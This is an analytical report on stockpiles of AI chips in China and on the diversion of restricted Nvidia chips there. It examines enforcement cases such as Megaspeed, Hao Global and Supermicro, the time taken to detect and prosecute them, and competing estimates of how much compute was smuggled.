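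By then, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would cover only 80,000 to 110,000 chips at $22,000 to $30,000 each. Either Nvidia recorded most of the stored chips elsewhere, or the Hong Kong estimate is too high. If the estimate is accurate, Beijing could release more computing power with one decision than China obtained from all its H20s.

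### Memory and processors for Huawei

Huawei's Ascend AI chips need a processor and high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei had obtained foreign supplies of both. The United States did not control the memory until December 2024, so earlier sales by South Korean companies were generally lawful. American rules already prohibited the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced processors for Huawei, but some TSMC-made processors reached Huawei anyway. An earlier rule would have reduced Huawei's memory stockpile, while limiting its processor stockpile required faster detection of the breach.

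It is hard to tell how much of the memory was advance buying. The best clue is an analysis cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which forecasts that Huawei will make 800,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025 but only about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remains scarce. The committee attributes the high 2025 figure to a memory stockpile from "a foundry's potential export control violation". Foundries such as TSMC make processors, not this kind of memory, so the phrase probably combines the processor and memory stockpiles.

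A 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's TPP. If the forecast is right and the whole 500,000-chip drop comes from the stockpile running out, the stored parts added about 375,000 H100-equivalents in one year, more than all the H20s. But the US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and press reports put output at about 250,000 910C equivalents. If those figures are right, Huawei either had a much smaller stockpile or had used little of it.

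### How long stockpiles stay useful

AI chips probably last between three and six years, according to Epoch AI, and IFP found that developers have trained frontier models on earlier generations for about four years. A stockpile loses importance well before it wears out, because the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. A stock equal to three months of world sales today would equal about five weeks of sales a year from now and a little over two days after four years. Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI), nine times China's entire stock of H20s.

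The stock of H20s matters more to Chinese developers, who cannot freely buy the new chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.7 million H100s, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The H20s would make up about 8 per cent of that. If export controls keep China's total from growing as quickly as world supply, the H20s' share of China's total will fall more slowly than their share of world supply.

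Stockpiled high-bandwidth memory stays valuable as long as memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip. One batch can turn thousands of otherwise useless processors into working AI chips, but a manufacturer can use it only once. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, plans to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, and if it succeeds, the imported stockpile will matter much less.

Chipmaking machines stay useful for longer than chips. Suppose a year's delay lets a country import either 100,000 AI chips or enough machines to make 40,000 a year. After five years, most of the imported chips are obsolete or worn out, while the machines have made 200,000 chips, and the later chips can use better designs. Old lithography machines also hold their value. ASML sold 28 used systems in 2023, and second-hand dealers reportedly supplied 11 of the 42 lithography machines that China imported that November.

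So far, China has made fewer AI chips with its imported machines than one might expect from the number of machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP found only limited growth since 2020 in China's capacity to make advanced processors. Making AI chips also requires other equipment, skilled engineers and memory, and older lithography machines waste more of each wafer when they print the finest circuits. Foreign governments can still reduce the machines' output by restricting spare parts and repairs, but a chip already running in a Chinese data centre doesn't need further support from its manufacturer.

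## How long does it take to detect and punish chip diversion?

Diversion means sending restricted chips to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Unlike buying H20s before the United States restricted them, it breaks American law from the first shipment, and it continues until someone notices and acts. In three American prosecutions, the charge or guilty plea came 12, 13 and 34 months after the first shipment. The largest suspected case, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, has moved more slowly. American officials began investigating the company in 2024 but did not put it on a trade blacklist until November 2026, and by the start of December they had still not established that it broke the law.

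### The cases and their dates

Most entries in the table are allegations. A dash marks a date or value that the agencies and reporters named below do not give.

| Case and status | First shipment | First official suspicion | Intervention | Charge or penalty | Outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed (suspected) | 2023 (imports, not proven diversion) | 2024 | Inspection in June 2025, blacklisting in November 2026 | None reported | Inquiries still open | At least $4.6 billion imported, amount diverted unknown |
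| Supermicro employees (alleged) | – | – | March 2026 | March 2026 | Co-founder pleaded not guilty | $2.5 billion |
| Hao Global (admitted) | October 2024 | – | – | October 2025 | Guilty pleas, sentencing set for February 2026 | At least $160 million, including attempts |
| Singapore server case (alleged) | – | February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025, more by July 2026 | No reported verdict | – |
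| Applied Materials (penalised) | – | – | – | February 2026 | $252 million penalty | $126 million |
| Cadence (admitted) | – | – | – | July 2025 | $95 million penalty, $45 million in forfeitures | – |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | October 2022 | – | – | August 2025 | – | About $1 million from one Chinese payer, plus other payments |
| Janford Realtor (alleged) | October 2024 | – | – | November 2025 | – | Nearly $4 million in payments |
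| Failed server orders (alleged) | None reported | – | Seller's own checks, after October 2023 | March 2026 | – | $170 million order, not delivered |

The case of Hao Global, a Houston company, has the firmest dates because its owner pleaded guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas reports in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that he and others exported or tried to export H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. He and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, 12 months after the exports began and about five months after they ended. Prosecutors did not announce the case until December, by which time agents had arrested two more men. Authorities seized over $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation.

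The ALX Solutions case took much longer to reach court. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that ALX's founders set up the company in California 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it allegedly exported. Prosecutors charged two people 34 months later. By then the first chips were almost three years old, so even a successful prosecution would come after most of their useful life for training frontier models had passed.

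The interval also depends on the starting point. In the case of Janford Realtor, a Florida front company, the alleged conspiracy began in September 2023, 26 months before the indictment. But the only completed shipments described in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) contained 400 A100s and began in October 2024, 13 months before the indictment. Law enforcement disrupted two other attempts, involving H100s and H200s.

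The Supermicro case is the largest prosecution by value. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They did not charge Supermicro itself. Two months later, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials suspected a Bangkok firm was the intermediary and Alibaba was one of several final customers. The reported dates do not show how long the alleged scheme ran before anyone noticed it.

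Applied Materials shipped chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, and Cadence's employees transferred chip design technology to a Chinese university. Neither company diverted AI chips. Gerut puts all the penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced over 12 months for semiconductor technology reaching China at nearly $420 million, and the two companies' civil penalties account for more than four-fifths of that. Applied's penalty was twice the value of the equipment. That is a serious deterrent for a large American company, which has assets and a reputation to protect, unlike a front company created for one scheme.

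### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, once part of a Chinese gaming company, launched as an AI cloud business in 2023. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, describes its early months in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). In October 2023, the United States extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly registered Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. The sellers did not apply for licences because their customer was officially Singaporean.

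By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. This figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator, which also reports that more than half of the chips were Blackwells. Nvidia first shipped Blackwell chips at the end of 2024, so most of Megaspeed's imports probably arrived after American officials had become suspicious.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) set out the official timeline in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, when the investigation was between six and 18 months old, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.

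*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 17,544 GB300 chips in Malaysian import records for November 2025, five months after Nvidia's ban. That is about 13 per cent of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia says it has kept the ban in place since June 2025, although the US Commerce Department has allowed it to send parts and replacements.

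A seller's own blacklist does not bind other sellers. McGuire writes that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because American export controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. If Aivres supplied Megaspeed, the first sale in the chain, to Aivres, needed no licence, so faster investigators could not have stopped it under the existing rules.

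It is unclear where all the chips are now. Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 short. Epoch AI also takes Bloomberg's reporting to suggest that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Neither discrepancy proves diversion, since a company can keep chips in storage. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they had no Megaspeed hardware.

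Accounts differ on why the inquiry then slowed down. The joint statement says only that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June inspection. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a more detailed New York Times report. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents on the case, saying a senior Commerce official had permitted the contact. The agents declined a meeting. A Commerce official told the newspaper that the senior official had instructed the agents to follow the rules strictly, but some colleagues thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. This sequence does not establish that Nvidia's emails caused the pause.

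BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection and between 23 and 35 months after the inquiry began. It also listed six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS had to cite only a "significant risk" of diversion, which is far easier to show than a crime, so the criminal inquiry does not fully explain the wait. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the Treasury secretary publicly blamed the Commerce secretary for the delay, and President Trump said the Commerce secretary was being careful not to upset China. If Trump was right, at least part of the delay was a diplomatic choice rather than a failure of detection.

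Listing Megaspeed in June 2025 might have prevented the November delivery, but most of the Blackwell chips had already arrived by June. Stopping those chips would have required acting within months of the first suspicion, on much thinner evidence.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and calls its business "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reported on 1 December that the authorities had not established an export control violation. Chinese customers used some of the chips over the internet, which American rules did not generally prohibit until November 2026.

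### What Singapore found

Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed, but for months the two governments did not coordinate. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, dates the start of the inquiry to February 2025. Police and customs officers suspected several companies of making false declarations when they bought servers. The ministry says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS inspection.

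The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. To prove a false declaration, the police had to find out whether the servers had gone elsewhere from there, and the evidence was abroad. Supermicro gave limited cooperation, so in July 2025 the police asked the American authorities for help getting information from the company, and they repeated the request several times from September. By November 2026, 16 months after the first request, the ministry said it had still received little information or assistance about the company. American officials often depend on foreign governments for evidence, but in this case the delay was at least partly on the American side.

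In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. But they gave her a stern warning for providing information she knew to be inaccurate, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The inquiry continues into the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since it began.

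Singapore acted much faster in the separate server case, charging three men with fraud on 27 February 2025, the same month that its wider investigation opened. The charges concern false representations made to suppliers, so prosecutors did not have to begin by tracing every server. In March, the law minister said he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune (2025)). Singapore filed further fraud and money laundering charges in July 2026, 16 months after the first ones, and has now charged four people and four companies (Hsiao (2026)). A quick first charge can therefore stop suspects from trading without establishing where the hardware went.

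### Why cases take so long

BIS has a small enforcement budget. In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compares the $122 million that the federal government spent on policing export controls in 2025 with the $2.5 billion in goods involved in the Supermicro case alone. The comparison proves little by itself, because an enforcement budget need not match the value of the goods it protects. But BIS agents also police exports to Russia and Iran, and an AI chip case can involve shell companies, freight forwarders and bank records in several countries.

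Congress has responded by raising BIS's budget for the 2026 fiscal year by 23 per cent, or about $44 million, which implies a total of roughly $235 million. For 2027 the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, told her that most investigations take years and that those now under way probably won't lead to indictments for several more. Agents hired in 2027 may therefore have little effect on the number of completed cases before the end of the decade, though they could inspect warehouses much sooner.

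Licensing adds to the workload, which grew in 2026 with the case-by-case review of H200 sales and the new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Someone must check the conditions on each approved licence, and Morrison Foerster expects the growth in licensed trade to require more monitoring resources. Slow licensing does not itself let restricted chips through, because an honest exporter has to wait for an answer.

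#### Inspections abroad

BIS checks many exports by sending an officer to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. It has few officers abroad, but the 2026 budget provides for new ones in Taiwan and Finland, and Rybicki expects the bureau to add agents in transit countries such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. An inspection can provide an early warning, as when ALX Solutions failed a check in Singapore. But prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants used fake products to deceive American officials, so finding the right number of boxes does not prove that the real goods are there.

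The inspectors also need the host country's cooperation. The Singaporean ministry describes the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed as voluntary. Singapore's own police can act on a diverted server only if someone has also broken a Singaporean law. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that the two governments are setting up a mechanism to help enforce the American controls.

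Malaysia, where most of the relevant data centres are, does its own routine monitoring, which has included trade ministry visits to data centres that Megaspeed's affiliate rents there. In November 2026, the ministry denied having cleared Megaspeed and said it was checking for illegal re-exports (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). That was 17 months after the BIS inspection in Singapore. Each government has records of only part of a chip's route, and an investigator who needs records from three governments has to wait for the slowest.

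#### Criminal and civil cases

BIS can impose civil penalties, while the Justice Department prosecutes people who knowingly break the rules. Civil and criminal cases often run in parallel, and Cadence settled both in July 2025. Prosecutors sometimes prefer that BIS wait, because an interview or a penalty notice can alert suspects and give them time to destroy evidence. Prosecutors must also prove what a defendant knew, and a reseller several steps from the final buyer can plausibly claim to have known nothing.

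A pause of this kind is reasonable if the chips have stopped moving, but in Megaspeed's case they had not. Prosecutors could have kept gathering evidence while BIS restricted new sales, since the company already knew it was under investigation. It isn't public whether prosecutors asked BIS to hold off on the listing as well as on its inquiry.

Even the eventual listing left some doubt about its scope, because it omitted a footnote that BIS often adds to make clear that a ban covers foreign-made goods containing American technology. McGuire questioned whether BIS could block sales of AI chips without the footnote, since Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS rejected this reading and said that existing rules already cover all advanced AI chips. A company could still use McGuire's argument to contest the ban in court, though BIS's interpretation may well prevail.

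#### Checks by sellers

Governments leave much of the screening to the companies that sell chips. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. Each intermediary knows its own customer but may know little about who that customer sells to. Individual chips also become harder to trace once a server maker has installed them in a complete system.

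Smugglers can also deceive the seller. Hao Global's owner agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, which told The Wire China that he had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. To Lenovo, this looked like a domestic sale, which needs no export licence.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. According to McGuire, Huang would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and rejected responsibility for whom his customers sold to. Nvidia says that its due diligence has led to prosecutions and that it refuses to service diverted systems. Both claims may be true, but a seller earns money on every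 chip that passes its checks, and only a government can compel every company in the supply chain to disclose its records. Congress is considering several bills to strengthen enforcement.

Private checks can work faster than courts. In October 2023, a group that allegedly posed as buyers for a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing restricted chips, for $170 million. The supplier's compliance controls stopped the purchase. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Agents arrested one of the three suspects in March 2026, 29 months after the first order, and the other two surrendered three days later.

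### How the known cases mislead

The court record includes only discovered schemes, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten schemes start on the same day and investigators uncover one every six months. After three years they have found six, with an average time to discovery of 21 months, and the other four are still running. At the same pace, they will find the last one after five years, and the average for all ten will be 33 months. Any scheme that escapes detection is never included in the average.

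The same problem makes it hard to tell whether enforcement has become faster. ALX's alleged exports began in 2022 and led to charges 34 months later, while those of Hao Global and Janford began in October 2024 and led to charges after about a year. Investigators may well have become quicker. But if another scheme began in October 2024 and takes as long to charge as ALX's did, prosecutors won't charge anyone until August 2027, so the record can currently include only the faster cases from that month.

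Prosecutors' priorities also shape the sample. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the present administration, but that number depends on how many agents they assign to chips as well as how many people smuggle them. Schemes with a seller, warehouse or suspect in the United States are also more likely to reach American courts than schemes in which every participant is in Asia.

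Small shipments are easy to miss. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. Hao Global's exports and attempted exports were worth 12 times as much as all 50 combined. Prosecutors with limited staff have good reason to pursue the larger case, so the total volume of smuggling has to be estimated from something other than prosecutions.

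Long enforcement delays can also make the damage look greater than it was. A late indictment weakens deterrence, but the number of chips that reach China depends on when the shipments stop. An arrest came 29 months after the failed server orders of 2023, but neither order delivered a chip. Hao Global's exports ended five months before its owner pleaded guilty, and prosecutors spent part of the following two months pursuing other suspects.

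## How many restricted chips have been smuggled into China?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's study of April 2026. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's, or roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. Epoch's 90 per cent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

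The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's figures imply that China had lawfully bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the estimate and more than half at the high end.

### Two routes to the total

Epoch estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, once from chips diverted from the lawful supply chain outside the country and once from chips sold inside it.

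Epoch's diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from indictments and press reports, involving about 157,000 diverted or missing chips (282,000 H100-equivalents). Epoch left out attempts known to have failed. It reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered schemes. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

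The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and the New York Times almost 100. For that year, Epoch assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and that these sellers handled about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, while buyers arranged the rest themselves. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips in 2024, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips. Epoch's simulation repeats this calculation many times with random values from each range. For two years of smuggling, the median was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

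Epoch then drew random results from each of the two estimates and averaged them, giving more weight to diversion. The average has a narrower range than either estimate because an extreme result from one is usually offset by a more ordinary result from the other. If each method were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million, each would give the lowest value a third of the time, but their simple average would be that low only a ninth of the time. The median would also rise, from 500,000 to 650,000, because a high result pulls the average up further than a low one pulls it down. This is why Epoch's combined median is close to the higher of its two estimates even though the lower one had more weight.

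The narrower range is justified only if the two methods make independent errors. They may not, because five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale data. Treating the two results as alternatives, either of which could be right, gives a 90 per cent interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

### The diversion estimate by hand

Epoch assumes that about 80 per cent of what the allegations claim is accurate, which reduces 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 226,000. It estimates that about 25 per cent of smuggling has been detected, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent. (A note in the study gives 60 per cent as the upper limit.) Dividing the reduced figure by the share detected gives the estimated total.

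| Starting figure | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allegations at face value: 226,000 after the accuracy cut | 2.3 million | 900,000 | 280,000 |
| Supermicro and Megaspeed discounted: 153,000 after the accuracy cut | 1.5 million | 610,000 | 190,000 |

The first row is well above Epoch's own results because Epoch did not take the two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, at face value. Together they account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the alleged $2.5 billion worth of servers in China, so Epoch's simulation uses values between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it uses values between zero and 50,000 chips.

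The second row uses the midpoint of both ranges, and its results are close to the simulation's median of 530,000 and interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The results still differ because the simulation varies all the inputs at once, while the table varies only the detection rate.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch based its estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the estimated total depends heavily on the assumed rate, since lowering it from 80 per cent to 10 per cent multiplies the total by eight.

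Using a single detection rate may also be wrong, since small schemes are easier to miss than giant ones. If investigators have found half of the smuggling by giant schemes and a tenth of the rest, the discounted figures give a total of about 500,000. That is close to Epoch's median estimate of diversion, but almost half of the chips would have arrived through smaller schemes.

### Earlier estimates

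The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an earlier median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its model combines smuggling by shell companies, which buy small batches from resellers and re-export them, and by genuine cloud companies acting as fronts, which place large orders with manufacturers and send some of the chips on to China. The ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria later extended the estimate to 2025. The table shows Epoch's comparison of the three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

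| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The medians for the two years do not add up exactly to the combined median, which is normal for skewed distributions. Epoch's figures are higher than those from CNAS mainly because Epoch assumed that smugglers carried newer chips. It assumed that about 17 per cent of the 2024 chips were older A100s, compared with about a third in the CNAS estimate, and it included more of the powerful Blackwell chips in 2025.

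The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took its 2024 ranges for sellers and their volumes from CNAS. All three rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. Zakaria and both CNAS modellers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, also commented on Epoch's study. The main new evidence is in Epoch's diversion estimate, which uses indictments and reports that came out after the CNAS study.

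As a rough check outside its model, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 processors per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may have advertised the same chips, although many sellers do not advertise.

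Estimates of smuggling's share of Chinese compute vary even more than the chip counts. CNAS put smuggled chips at 1 to 40 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. Grunewald, cited in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, put them at between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity that year. Epoch's figure of a third is for all of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, after a year of much heavier smuggling.

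### Evidence from trade statistics

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on journalists finding smugglers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of roughly $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so the Malaysian route alone could account for more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

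The gap could have innocent causes. If a company makes a server in Malaysia and sells it through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips.

The highest recent figure is from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug et al., 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China by November 2026, excluding chips Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. Including the rest of the server and its cooling, an H100 needs closer to 1.5 kilowatts and a Blackwell about 2. On that basis, 1.5 gigawatts would be 750,000 to 1 million chips, or 1 million to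 1.7 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips.

The SemiAnalysis figure is higher than Epoch's estimate partly because it covers most of another year. If smuggling had continued at its 2025 rate, Epoch's median would have reached about 1.1 million by mid-November 2026. But the SemiAnalysis figure comes from a private model, so outsiders can't check most of the data behind it.

The firm later published some of its evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The paper found that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. It explains that much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where they went first. The category also includes ordinary servers.

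Prices are better evidence, as servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. At the Supermicro price, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median for all of 2025. Some of the trade may have been licensed H200s, which began to arrive in August.

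Records of individual purchases confirm far fewer chips. C4ADS reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Suppliers without the usual credentials had included them in much larger contracts. Adding the 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS also traced brings the total to perhaps 600 chips, or about a thousandth of Epoch's total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the records. The records identify some of the buyers, many of which have ties to the government and the defence industry, but they cover too few chips to test a national estimate.

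### What the Megaspeed disclosures change

Epoch published its estimate before most of the Megaspeed disclosures of autumn 2026. Its figure for the company depends on about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find during an audit. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. If Nvidia is right and none of the chips reached China, the hand calculation at a 25 per cent detection rate falls from about 610,000 H100-equivalents to 430,000. If all of them did, it rises to 790,000. One disputed audit affects the estimate this much because the calculation scales up the number of proven chips to allow for undetected ones.

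Grunewald cites a newer and much larger allegation, reported by The Information, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through Chinese companies. The report is based on two people who know her. The companies reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than half of the 466,000 in Epoch's median estimate, though some may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

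Epoch's estimate already includes a large allowance for undiscovered schemes, and this could be one of them, so adding its 240,000 chips to the total could count them twice, even if the report is accurate. If it is one of them, the detection rate was higher than Epoch assumed, and the total may hardly change. But if other schemes of this size remain hidden, the true total is probably nearer the top of Epoch's range.

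### Nvidia's denials and its chief executive's testimony

Nvidia can see much more of its supply chain than outside researchers can, but its public statements about smuggling have been unreliable. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years he was certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting the company's chips to China.

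On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said he had learned in 2024 that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, so he knew officials had suspicions when he denied in 2025 that there was any evidence of chip diversion.

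Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang defended his earlier statements to Senator Elizabeth Warren, saying "It was not a lie" because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. An investigation does not prove diversion, so his denial may have been sincere, but it still gave investors and officials a much more reassuring picture than the one he had.

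Huang's admission establishes that chips are being smuggled into China, but not how many. In a private interview with House investigators two days earlier, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to a committee summary cited in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The hearings did not establish the number of diverted chips, which McGuire considers the most important thing they could have established.

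Better figures may still emerge. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demands that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Nvidia has also introduced Fleet Intelligence, software to help locate its chips.

### Why smuggling tripled in 2025

Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The estimated number of chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000. The uncertainty intervals for the two years overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

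Newer chips explain most of the increase in smuggled computing power. If smugglers had moved 280,000 chips of the same types as in 2024, the total would have been about 263,000 H100-equivalents. Better chips added the other 217,000, or about two-thirds of the increase. Because world sales of computing power were growing about 2.5-fold a year, smugglers could triple the computing power they moved without taking a much larger share of supply. The two-thirds figure relies on Epoch's assumption that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. In support of that assumption, the Financial Times found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell, was the most sought-after smuggled chip and was widely available.

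Tighter rules probably contributed too, because the H20 ban of April to July 2025 left Chinese companies with fewer chips they could legally buy. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips during those months. By Epoch's conversion, that was about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or only 9 per cent of the year's estimated total, though the ban lasted roughly a quarter of the year. The newspaper's figure can't include every sale, so smuggling may still have surged.

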